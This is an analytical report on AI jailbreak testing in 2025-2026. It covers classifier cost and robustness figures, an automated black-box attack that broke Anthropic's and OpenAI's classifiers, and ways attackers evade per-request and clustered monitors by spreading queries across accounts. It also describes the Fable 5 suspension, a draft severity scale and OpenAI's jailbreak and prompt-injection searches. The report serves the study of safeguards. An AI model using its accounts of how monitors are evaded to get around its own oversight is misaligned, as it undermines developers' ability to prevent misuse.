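| Design | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts by red-teamers | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
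| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's headline 40-fold saving for the final system is relative to the exchange classifier, the most expensive of the four. The saving over the previous generation is about 29-fold, still enough that cost is no longer a serious objection to running classifiers on all traffic. In a trial on real traffic, Anthropic measured a refusal rate for the final system far below the 0.38% of February 2025, but most of that improvement came before the redesign.

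In 1,700 hours of attacks on the final system, red-teamers found no universal jailbreak and one high-risk jailbreak, which came after 30 hours of work. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes this as the strongest robustness of any system it evaluated, but the counts are too small to rank the designs with much confidence. If the final system were exactly as vulnerable per attempt as the two classifiers in sequence, the expected number of high-risk jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts would be 1.7, and the chance of seeing one or none would be 48%. Even at the previous generation's rate, that chance would be about 12%. These calculations treat attempts as independent, which they aren't, so the real uncertainty is larger. The results are good evidence that Anthropic made the system run on much less compute without making it dramatically weaker.

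More worryingly, a footnote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that expert red-teamers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the system that ran two classifiers in sequence, using automated tools and substantial effort. Bounty participants had found no jailbreak that drew fully detailed answers to every question from that system. So a month before the first fully automated success, Anthropic already had a case of a bounty missing universal jailbreaks.

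### February 2026: software finds a universal jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published in February 2026, reports the first fully automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers. The attack had black-box access, and its only feedback was whether each attempt was blocked. It produced a universal jailbreak that worked on harmful biology questions not used in the search. Anthropic confirmed that it knew of no earlier attack of this kind and that the result would have met its bounty's standard for a universal jailbreak. The attack also succeeded against the classifier that screened prompts for OpenAI's GPT-5.

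Breaking Anthropic's classifiers took about 660,000 queries and $330, and breaking OpenAI's took about 800,000 queries and $210. Participants testing *Constitutional Classifiers++* made about 114 attempts an hour. At that pace, 660,000 attempts would take roughly 5,800 hours, which is more hours than the central estimate for the original bounty.

The software was not especially efficient with its attempts. In 695,000 attempts on the previous-generation system, people had found four jailbreaks that got it to answer every question in at least half detail, or about one per 174,000 attempts. The comparison is rough because the systems and scoring differed, but it suggests that the software's main advantage was that each attempt cost a twentieth of a cent.

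Hours of human effort are therefore a poor measure of how well a classifier would withstand an automated attacker. Three thousand hours without a universal jailbreak may mean that none is easy to find, or only that people can't make enough attempts to find one. The budget that Clymer and colleagues assume for an amateur would pay for about 90 runs of the institute's search. Their safety case requires red-teamers to have resources comparable to an attacker's, so red-teamers now need automated tools too.

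An amateur would still have to obtain the software. The institute spent months developing it, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. The institute withheld the code, the attack strings and some details of the algorithm. It also notes that Anthropic designed the classifiers to resist less skilled attackers with smaller budgets. The claim that universal jailbreaks are hard to find therefore remained plausible for an amateur working alone, but it had become much less convincing for a capable group or anyone such a group might sell or give the result to.

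The result undermines the premise about quick repairs more seriously. Anthropic's method was to collect an attack, generate variations and retrain the classifier to recognise them. This works well when the next attack resembles the last one and takes another 50 hours of skilled work to find. But an attacker with working search software can run it again on the repaired classifier for a few hundred dollars. The institute therefore warns that improving the classifiers alone may not be enough.

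The attack was also limited to the classifiers. To get past the models' own refusal training, which the institute considers much easier to defeat, it used a basic human-made jailbreak. The institute names its target as Constitutional Classifiers, not the ++ version, so the result doesn't establish how the newer system would have performed.

Anthropic continued to rely heavily on human testers. Its Risk Report of the same month describes a standing bounty that has more than 100 active participants a month and pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak. In the report, Anthropic also says it generally runs a dedicated bounty before making a major change to its classifiers. Later in 2026, it compared human testers directly with an automated system.

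### Monitoring across requests

A search of this kind is cheap, but it leaves hundreds of thousands of related requests in the developer's logs, many of them blocked. A classifier that judges each request separately does not use this history, so even after blocking an attacker 100,000 times, it treats the next attempt as if it were the first. The institute recommends monitoring traffic in batches to detect suspicious patterns. It ran its own search on accounts that the companies had agreed not to ban, and says that repeated flags would probably have led to a ban on ordinary accounts.

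As a rough calculation, suppose that half of the 660,000 queries were blocked and that the developer closed each account after 100 blocks. The search would use up 3,300 accounts. Creating that many would be a nuisance for a criminal group and probably beyond most amateurs, so the same search would be much harder than the $330 bill suggests if the developer were trying to stop the attacker. The institute's result therefore shows that classifiers judging one request at a time are insufficient, but it doesn't show how well a complete system would do.

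As a related measure, Anthropic's ASL-3 plan called for running more powerful classifiers over past conversations to find jailbreaks that the live ones had missed. This is not the same as looking for patterns across conversations. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said it had "de-emphasized" the classifier monitoring because the results had not been actionable enough. The institute says that Anthropic and OpenAI have since developed measures against its attack.

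An attacker can also spread requests over many accounts, so that no single account looks suspicious. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that gives each request a suspicion score and groups it with similar requests from other users. When enough evidence builds up in a group, a language model reads the group's most suspicious requests together and decides whether they belong to one harmful project. Most requests never reach that stage, so the monitor adds almost no delay to about 99% of traffic.

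In simulated traffic, this monitor caught cyberattacks split across accounts about 30% earlier than one that judged each conversation separately. Brown and colleagues had not designed it to catch ordinary jailbreaks, but it did so during two months of red-teaming because attackers reused variants of the same jailbreak on different accounts. The monitor's advantage shrank as they added more harmless traffic. This is a significant limitation for a company with hundreds of millions of users, since the experiments used at most 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

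Attackers can adapt to this layer as well. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence that judges similar requests together, without giving it any information about accounts. The defence cut the success rate of the institute's attack from 77% to zero, but attackers who adapted to it still got through.

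## April to July 2026: what counts as a universal jailbreak

Anthropic's 2025 bounties required a jailbreak to get answers to a fixed list of questions about weapons. In spring 2026, concern shifted to cyberattacks carried out by AI agents, and a list of questions is a poor test for those. By June, a dispute over how much one jailbreak mattered had taken a leading model off the market for 19 days.

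### Why concern moved to cyberattacks

Someone who gets a chatbot to explain how to grow a virus still has months of laboratory work to do, but an agent can carry out much of a cyberattack itself. By April 2026, the best models were doing so in tests. The UK AI Security Institute ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos ten times on a simulated 32-step attack on a company. Mythos finished three times, and no earlier model had finished at all. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then finished two of ten runs, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Ten runs each are too few to show a real difference between the models. Anthropic had expected its competitors to need six to eighteen months to catch up, but OpenAI caught up in about one month.

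OpenAI designs its cyber safeguards around three possible disasters: an intrusion into industrial control systems, a flaw in widely used software that lets an attack spread by itself, and a multi-billion-dollar intrusion into international banking. Causing any of these takes a long chain of actions, so a jailbreak would have to keep working for hundreds of turns. OpenAI is less concerned about jailbreaks that work for only one task.

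Cyber safeguards are also harder to design than weapons safeguards. Hardly anyone has a good reason to ask how to purify a nerve agent, but security professionals break into computers every day with the owners' permission. Anthropic sorts cyber requests to its Fable 5 model into four categories:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power supply, help attackers far more than defenders.
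- High-risk dual uses include developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a vulnerability) and moving from one compromised machine to another. Professionals do both in authorised tests.
- Low-risk dual uses include scanning public systems and finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find.
- Benign uses include fixing known bugs and reading security logs.

In the second category, legitimate and criminal work can look identical. A classifier can't determine from the text who is asking or with what authority. Anthropic therefore aims to block that category for everyone until it can better restrict access to trusted people. It also blocks a large part of the third category as a safety margin.

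### Six hours to break GPT-5.5

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 with extra protection against its use as an agent to search for vulnerabilities on a large scale or chain several exploits together. The UK AI Security Institute tested these safeguards and found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including those in which the model acted as an agent over many turns. OpenAI reports in the model's system card that an expert red-teamer took six hours to develop the jailbreak.

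OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards. The institute tried to check them but could not verify that the final set-up worked, because the version it received was misconfigured. Other outside testers tested the final set-up in separate campaigns, and it blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks they had found. Their results don't show whether the institute's jailbreak, or a close variant of it, still worked on the released model. The institute later found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its tests of GPT-5.6, so the changes had at least not made such jailbreaks rare.

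The model's own training probably didn't help much. On difficult cyber requests taken from real traffic, GPT-5.5 broke OpenAI's policy 7.2% of the time, twice as often as GPT-5.4 (3.6%). On synthetic requests, the two models' rates were almost equal. The test includes both kinds of request, harmful and harmless, so some of these failures may be unnecessary refusals, but the results give no sign that the more capable model was better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

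### What expert time measures

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, provides figures to compare with the six hours. It compares two leading systems released six months apart. For the first, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack that got answers to requests about biological misuse. For the second, an expert spent more than seven hours and had to invent a new attack, a difference the institute gives as about 40-fold. The institute still found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

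The improvement was concentrated in the places where companies had worked hardest. Xander Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's testing at the institute, gave these approximate figures:

| Comparison | Harder to break | Easier to break |
|---|---|---|
| One model, different subjects | 5 hours (biological misuse) | 10 minutes (other harmful requests) |
| Recent models from different companies | 5 hours | 30 minutes |

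A company can therefore report real progress on biology in the same week that someone takes only minutes to break its model on another subject. Greater capability does little to close these gaps. When the institute compared models' scores on a hard science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The institute attributes most of the rest to how much effort developers put into their defences.

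By these standards, six hours for a cyber jailbreak of GPT-5.5 is respectable. It is close to the best figures for biology a year earlier and far above the ten minutes needed for less protected subjects. But Davies said his team developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders made progress, so the time could stay the same even if both attacks and defenses improved greatly.

Davies calls expert time a "pretty rough metric". If a success is equally likely in every hour of searching, one success after six hours is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true average anywhere from 1.6 to 237 hours. Comparisons are more informative when the gap is very large. If two systems were equally hard to break and the institute had searched each of them once, there would be only about a 2% chance of the second taking at least 42 times as long as the first (seven hours against ten minutes). The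 chance of at least a tenfold gap, like the one between companies, would be about 9%. The institute also chose which pairs to present, so chance is a somewhat better explanation than these percentages suggest.

The institute expects a novice would take far longer than its experts to develop an attack like the seven-hour one. It argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models are worthwhile even if they eventually fail, because they give defenders time to prepare before criminals can use the same abilities cheaply.

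### The Claude Fable 5 dispute

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic supplied with fewer safeguards to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. Anthropic says this model finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5's safeguards are supposed to prevent the public from using those abilities. When its classifiers flag a request as sensitive, the system passes the request to an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8.

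Soon after the release, a well-known jailbreaker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator announced that he had got around the restrictions and posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic said he had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, but had not got past the separate classifiers that guard against the worst harms. The company added that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained only general information already public. The fallback may explain part of the confusion, since a user who thinks he has broken Fable 5 may be reading an answer from Opus 4.8.

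In a second finding, Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. After the US government learned of their report, the Commerce Department used export controls on the afternoon of 12 June to order Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it shut both models down for everyone. Simon Willison, a programmer who was running a script to detect the shutdown, lost access less than five hours after the order arrived. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls.

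#### Anthropic's case

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow. It said that government, private and internal testers had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. It also said that the demonstration it reviewed had revealed a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no leading company could release a new model, because every safeguard in use is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks.

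Its later tests supported the point about other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Eight models, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of the exploit.

Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, read the report at Anthropic's request and says the company did not pay her. In a passage Willison quotes, she says the successful requests were ordinary defensive ones and the researchers needed several manual steps to turn the output into scripts for testing patches. She doesn't think anyone could remove this ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs.

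#### The government's case

The government's reasoning is less clear, because the order cited national security powers but, according to Anthropic, gave no details of the threat. Willison also quotes an Axios report in which a source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that a change of attitude might resolve the dispute, if it meant officials no longer felt dismissed. Personal relations may have played a part.

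There is a reasonable case for caution without them. Fable 5 had the abilities of Mythos 5, and only safeguards kept the public from using them. Within three days of the release, someone had got past those safeguards. Officials could not yet know how much further the technique might go, and the company telling them not to worry had a lot of money at stake.

Anthropic's comparison with weaker models doesn't fully answer this concern. It shows that the Amazon researchers' results were available elsewhere, but not the most their technique could have obtained, because anyone testing a jailbreak on easy vulnerabilities will get results that weaker models can match. A better test would apply the same technique to vulnerabilities that only a Mythos-level model can find.

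The exploit code also complicates Anthropic's account. The company said the technique gave access only to routine defensive work that its safety margin was blocking as a precaution. Yet its list of categories, published after the dispute, puts exploit development under high-risk dual use, which it intends to block. The code may have been only a way to check a patch, but the boundary between routine and high-risk work is less clear than Anthropic's description implies.

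On the public evidence, Anthropic was right that nobody had demonstrated a universal jailbreak. The order was also poorly suited to the danger, because even if Anthropic had been able to apply it as written, American criminals would have kept access and foreign criminals could have got the same demonstrated help from other models.

#### The return

Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing the evidence with Amazon and the government, and trained the classifier that now blocks the reported technique. Anthropic says the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

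Anthropic also promised to give government evaluators earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks.

### Anthropic's draft severity scale

Officials and companies had no agreed way to say how serious a jailbreak was. In July Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four dimensions and adds up the scores.

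**Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. A jailbreak gets the top score, 4, if its output matches the level of a human expert or greatly speeds up experts' work, and misuse would have severe consequences. Unreliable output scores lower because the attacker needs expertise to pick out the parts that work. A jailbreak that scores zero is rated CJS-0 without further assessment.

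**Breadth** is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack on which the same technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero. This dimension comes closest to measuring universality, and it treats universality as a matter of degree.

**Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack. The assessor assumes the attacker already has the recipe. A technique that works on the first try scores high, and one that needs skilled prompting and many retries scores low.

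**Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get the jailbreak technique. A public technique gets the highest score, while one that took months of specialist work or that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential gets zero.

The total sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise if, for instance, the jailbreak has revealed a critical vulnerability in widely used software or the developer has no quick way to fix the problem.

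Suppose a hobbyist finds an odd way of phrasing questions that gets a model to list the outdated components in a bakery's website. The model normally blocks such questions as a precaution. The phrasing scores well on breadth because it works on any website and for many known flaws, and it scores well on ease because it works the first time. It gets the maximum score for discoverability because the hobbyist has posted it on a public forum. But a free scanning tool produces the same list, so the capability gain is zero. The other three scores therefore don't count, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

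Now suppose that the list includes one flaw that no scanner can detect. The capability gain is then above zero, so all the other points count. Whether an assessor scores the gain as zero or slight could therefore change the rating by more than one level.

Anthropic illustrates the same rule with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell that month would have been serious. Scanners now detect it, so the same jailbreak would be CJS-0 today.

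Measuring against existing tools makes sense, because an attacker gains little from jailbreaking a model to get something available elsewhere. But it also means that one company's weak safeguards can lower the severity scores of jailbreaks in other companies' models. If Mythos-level hacking became freely available from any developer, a jailbreak that exposed it in Fable 5 would score zero. GPT-5.5's result on the simulated company attack shows how quickly competitors can catch up, although OpenAI's safeguards restricted what the public could do with that model.

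The rule also favours Anthropic's side of the June dispute. If weaker models could produce everything the Amazon researchers obtained with their technique, the finding would rate CJS-0 under the draft, no matter how many people knew of the technique or could use it. The reasoning may still be correct, but Anthropic was not a neutral author, because it had just lost its main product over such a finding.

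Gleave and his co-author Rich Barton-Cooper support the framework but object that developers usually grade jailbreaks themselves, under rubrics that outsiders can't see. Developers have a reason to understate severity, because they like to advertise that their models withstood testing. Publishing a scale makes their grading easier to challenge, but Gleave and Barton-Cooper would also prefer an independent organisation to do the grading.

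### Different tests for "universal"

OpenAI, Anthropic and FAR.AI define a universal jailbreak in similar words but differ on how many requests it must work on and how good the answers must be.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), FAR.AI's comparison of leading models, defines a jailbreak as universal if its attack success rate exceeds 75% in at least one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. The table compares this threshold with the tests that the two companies use.

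| Test | Breadth required | Quality required |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, first round | Several example requests | Meets a grading rubric for cyber or biology |
| OpenAI, second round | Long tasks from benchmarks such as CyberGym | The model completes the tasks |
| Anthropic, 2025 weapons bounty | All ten set questions | At least half the detail of an unguarded model |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 cyber safeguards | A "wide range" of cyber capabilities | No numerical threshold |
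| FAR.AI | Over 75% of requests in one domain | Practical help with the request |

A jailbreak that gets useful answers to 80% of requests about chemical weapons, and fails on everything else, would be universal by FAR.AI's test. It would probably fail in Anthropic's bounty, which requires success on all ten questions. If it had an independent 80% chance of success on each question, its chance of answering all ten would be about 11% (0.8 to the tenth power). It could pass OpenAI's first round, but it would solve nothing on CyberGym.

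A second hypothetical jailbreak lets an agent find vulnerabilities and develop exploits over hundreds of steps, but the classifiers still stop it from writing malware or ransomware. Overall, it succeeds on 60% of cyber requests. FAR.AI would not count it as universal. OpenAI would count it and treat it as urgent, because it keeps working through the kind of long task that worries the company most. Under Anthropic's definition for Fable 5, the answer depends on whether two capabilities count as a wide range. This jailbreak is probably more useful to a capable hacker than the first, although its success rate is lower.

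The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds an accuracy requirement that the numerical thresholds lack. A strong universal jailbreak must extract forbidden information almost as accurately as a similar model without safeguards would provide it. A jailbreak that makes the model much less capable would fail this test but could pass one that counts only compliance.

The word "universal" also doesn't indicate how hard anyone searched. In July 2026, FAR.AI (Timm and colleagues) found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol, while the institute found them in every round of its own tests. The difference in definitions probably explains little of that disagreement. FAR.AI tried fixed combinations of mostly public techniques and deliberately left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies. The institute's experts could adapt their attacks and see the monitor's reasoning as they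 worked.

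## July 2026: OpenAI's search with 700,000 GPU hours

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July 2026, it ran its own automated search for universal jailbreaks in the model. OpenAI describes the search in three short paragraphs of an 80-page system card. The search used more than 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours across optimisation-based search, reinforcement learning and test-time search, the three families of methods that researchers had developed by 2024.

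OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), published two weeks earlier on 26 June, gives the same total of GPU hours and the same results, so the search had already got at least that far. At the time, OpenAI was limiting the model to a small group of partners at the US government's request. The preview card has no section on outsiders' attempts to jailbreak the model. The July card added one, and the attempts it describes make the search look much less thorough.

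### What 700,000 GPU hours amounts to

A year has 8,760 hours, so 700,000 GPU hours is one A100 running for about 80 years, or 1,000 of them running for 29 days. (The unit converts work on newer, faster chips into A100 hours, so OpenAI probably used fewer chips or less time.)

OpenAI doesn't say what the search cost. Assuming an A100 rents for $1.50 an hour, 700,000 GPU hours would cost about $1.05 million. Rental prices vary a lot, though. The total would be $700,000 at $1 an hour and $1.75 million at $2.50.

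The middle figure is about 3,200 times the $330 that the UK AI Security Institute spent on queries when it broke Anthropic's classifiers in February. The comparison is unfair to OpenAI because the $330 excludes months of development, while OpenAI's total may include training its attackers and running a very large target model. The middle figure would also have paid an expert charging $200 an hour for about 5,250 hours, or more than two years of full-time work.

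### What OpenAI does not publish

It is hard to judge a search from its budget alone. OpenAI leaves out most of what an outsider would need:

- **The split between the three methods.** The methods differ in how much each attempt costs, so the same total could cover very different numbers of attempts.
- **The number of jailbreaks found**, and how many of them were really different. OpenAI gives scores only for the best one.
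- **The stopping rule.** Stopping after a long stretch with no new findings is much better evidence than stopping because the launch date has arrived.
- **A curve of findings against computing**, which would show whether discoveries were drying up.
- **The judge that guided the search.** CyberGym, the benchmark OpenAI used to score the jailbreaks it found, is too slow to run on every candidate, so something quicker almost certainly did the sorting.
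- **An equivalent result for biology**, the other field in which OpenAI rates the model's capability as High.

The curve is the most serious omission. If the best jailbreak turned up after 500 GPU hours, an attacker with similar tools and access could have found it for $750, at $1.50 an hour. If it turned up after 600,000 hours, the price would be $900,000. Both cases fit the total that OpenAI published, but a criminal group with a modest budget could afford only the first.

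OpenAI explains that the public card summarises an internal report, which contains details that could help attackers. That is a good reason to withhold the jailbreaks, and perhaps which method worked best, but a weaker reason to withhold a count or a stopping rule.

### GPT-Red, a separate attacker

Six days after the July card, OpenAI described GPT-Red, its other large automated attacker. *GPT-Red* (2026) is about prompt injection, not the jailbreak search.

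In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who wants forbidden help, whereas in a typical prompt injection the user is the victim. For example, a user asks an agent to summarise their email, and one of the emails contains an instruction to send the user's files to a stranger. A model can resist this by doing only what its user asked, but that doesn't help against a jailbreak, because the harmful request comes from the user. Injections are also easier to score, because software can check whether the files left the computer, while someone has to judge whether an answer about malware is useful to a criminal.

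In GPT-Red's self-play training, each practice scenario specified what the attacker controlled, such as a banner on a web page or a tool's output. The defenders also had to complete their original task to earn a reward, so they couldn't win by refusing everything. OpenAI then used the finished attacker to write injections for training GPT-5.6. The company compares the computing power involved to that used in some of its largest post-training runs (the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant), but it gives no figure and doesn't say whether any of it counts towards the 700,000 hours.

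In a test against the older GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human red-teamers in 13%. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's "direct" injections, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions. But Sol had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so this mainly shows that it learned to resist this particular attacker. Instructions hidden in outside material remained harder to resist. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that robustness to them rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra, which means that about one attempt in 27 had worked before.

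By September, OpenAI was also using attackers such as GPT-Red to write jailbreak prompts for its tests of Astra. But the 84% versus 13% result was for injections. OpenAI has published no similar evidence that its jailbreak search for GPT-5.6 did better than people, and the outside tests suggest it did worse.

### Four scores on CyberGym

OpenAI measured its best jailbreak on *CyberGym* (2025), a set of 1,507 real vulnerabilities from 188 software projects. The model receives a written description of a flaw and the project's code, and must produce a test that triggers the flaw. When *CyberGym* was released, the best combinations of agent and model succeeded about 20% of the time. The tasks are close enough to real security work that using the benchmark also uncovered 34 previously unknown vulnerabilities.

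A CyberGym task can take hundreds of tool calls, in each of which the model issues a command and reads the result. A jailbreak has to keep working through all of them, and the model has to stay competent. OpenAI reports four scores.

| Set-up | Tasks solved | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| No jailbreak, no blocking | 83.6% | The model's ability |
| Jailbreak, no blocking | 83.0% | Capability loss from the jailbreak |
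| Jailbreak, safeguards as they stood in the first internal campaign | 10.0% | How often the attack got past every safeguard and finished the task |
| Same jailbreak, after further fixes | 0% | Whether the fixes stop this attack |

#### Almost no capability loss

The difference between 83.6% and 83.0% is too small to show that the jailbreak reduced performance. If OpenAI ran all 1,507 tasks once in each set-up, the gap is about nine tasks, and two runs of the same system would typically differ by more than that by chance.

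This is far from the average loss of about 40% that Zhu and colleagues saw in their preliminary agent test, but they averaged over a group of jailbreaks, while OpenAI reports the best result of a search. Their result for the strongest attack they studied, the UK AI Security Institute's automated one from February, is much closer, with Opus 4.6 losing just 2% of its performance on science questions at the highest reasoning effort. They also found that the versions of that attack that best evaded the classifier didn't do more damage to the answers. A developer therefore can't count on attackers having to accept worse answers to avoid detection.

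Sol solved 83.6% of the tasks without a jailbreak once OpenAI turned blocking off, so its refusal training was not the obstacle. The tasks involved reproducing known flaws, which defenders do every day. The two lower scores mostly measure how well the monitors around the model worked.

Sol needed those monitors. It followed OpenAI's policy 98.1% of the time on cyber requests drawn from real traffic, up from 92.8% for GPT-5.5. But it was only about as robust as GPT-5.5 against attackers who adapted over several turns. In September, OpenAI reported that Sol had refused only 59% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 91.5% for Astra.

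#### What 10% means

Even a ten per cent success rate would mean about 150 completed tasks on the full benchmark, or roughly one in eight of those the jailbroken model could solve with blocking turned off.

It also takes a very good jailbreak to score that high on tasks this long. As a rough model, suppose that a task takes *n* tool calls, that each one gets past the safeguards with probability *q*, and that a single block ends the task. Then

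score ≈ 83% × qⁿ

For a task of 200 calls, a score of 10% requires *q* to be about 98.9%. The safeguards would miss the attack in almost every check, and would stop it only because they run so many checks.

By the same formula, if the fixes lowered *q* from 98.9% to 95%, the expected number of tasks solved out of 1,507 would fall from about 150 to less than one. OpenAI would report 0%, even though the jailbreak would still get a single answer 19 times out of 20. This is only an illustration of what a 0% score could miss, because real blocks are not independent of one another and OpenAI doesn't publish a rate per call. Single answers matter less for cyberattacks, where OpenAI is mainly worried about long tasks, than for biology, where a few good answers might be useful.

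#### What 0% means

The zero successes are strong evidence that the attack OpenAI tested rarely works on tasks like these. If OpenAI ran every task once, the attack's true success rate on such tasks is very probably below 0.2%.

But OpenAI knew the attack when it made the fixes, so the score shows only that the company repaired a fault it had already found. It doesn't measure how well the system would resist the next jailbreak, which might exploit the same weakness in another form or a different weakness. Anthropic's 2025 repair test was more informative because it included attacks that the repaired classifier had not trained on. An even better test would be to rerun the whole search on the repaired system with the same budget and publish the new best score. OpenAI reports no such score for GPT-5.6.

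Even people who read system cards closely can overestimate the 0% result. OpenAI reported it for one universal jailbreak, but the blogger thezvi's review of the June card, *GPT-5.6*, described it as holding against universal jailbreaks, in the plural.

He also questions the choice to concentrate on universal jailbreaks. An attack can fall well short of unlocking everything without having to be rebuilt at every turn, and a single turn could last for hours or days. A jailbreak that unlocks only one kind of work, such as searching one company's code for flaws, might never count as universal and still be very useful. thezvi thinks OpenAI's focus is reasonable as long as attackers can't automate the making of new jailbreaks, but the institute had already automated it in February.

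### What outside testers found

Four private red-teaming organisations, which OpenAI doesn't name, had access to the GPT-5.6 safeguards from 3 June and tested them for more than a month. OpenAI says that they used both people and software, and that they already knew its policies and how its models tend to fail because they had worked with it on many launches. They had grey-box access to the safeguards and attacked them through a special connection that behaved like the real product.

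OpenAI tested the universal jailbreaks the teams found on CyberGym and on ExploitBench, a harder benchmark in which the model has to turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits. ExploitBench gives credit for each step towards control of the program, so it can measure how much progress a jailbreak allows even when the attacker doesn't gain full control. OpenAI says it mitigated all the teams' findings before launch, but doesn't say how many there were or how they scored.

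The UK AI Security Institute worked in rounds in which it reported jailbreaks, OpenAI improved the system, and the institute attacked again. It found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some let the model complete long agent tasks that involved finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, apparently without making it less capable.

| Searcher | Effort | Access | Result |
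|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's automated search | Over 700,000 GPU hours | Undisclosed, though OpenAI owns the whole system | Best jailbreak solved 10.0% of CyberGym tasks, then 0% after fixes |
| Four private organisations | More than a month | Classifier labels and the monitor's reasoning | Undisclosed number of findings, all mitigated before launch |
| UK AI Security Institute | Several rounds, often hours per jailbreak | The same, plus exact policy wording | Universal cyber jailbreaks in every round |

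OpenAI is more cautious about the institute's findings than about those of the private teams. It says only that, as of launch, it had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the specific jailbreaks, and it reports no score for them after the fixes. The institute expected more testing to find similar jailbreaks.

There is some indirect evidence that the fixes were narrow. Between OpenAI's June card and its July card two weeks later, the monitor's overall recall in cybersecurity went from 81.6% to 80.6%. Recall on prompts rose by about three points, while recall on generated text fell by about one. If the test set stayed the same, the repairs left the monitor about as good at recognising dangerous cyber work in general as before. OpenAI may have made its improvements in other layers, so this is only suggestive.

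### Whether the search failed

OpenAI's search used the equivalent of 80 years of computing on one chip, and a government team then found universal jailbreaks in the same model within hours. The team's best attacks also seem to have been more dangerous, since they completed long agent tasks. The search's best attack did so only 10% of the time, even before the fixes.

The usual defence is that the institute had an unrealistic advantage, because a criminal would have only black-box access. This is a good reason to think a real attacker would take longer than the institute, perhaps much longer.

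The institute's grey-box access affects what its result implies about criminals, but it doesn't explain why the institute found attacks that OpenAI's search apparently had not. OpenAI wrote the policies, trained the classifiers and holds the weights of every model involved, so it could give its own software everything it gave the institute and more. Either it did, and a few experts beat the software without any advantage in access, or OpenAI restricted its own search and should disclose that.

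"Apparently" is necessary here because OpenAI doesn't say how far the two sets of findings overlapped, or which rounds came after which fixes. In an early round, the institute may have found something that the search had already found but OpenAI hadn't yet fixed. This is less likely for the later rounds, when OpenAI had been making fixes for weeks.

OpenAI could settle much of this with data it must already have. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The same arithmetic works for jailbreaks. If one search finds *a* kinds, another finds *b*, and *m* kinds appear in both, the total is roughly

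N ≈ ab / m

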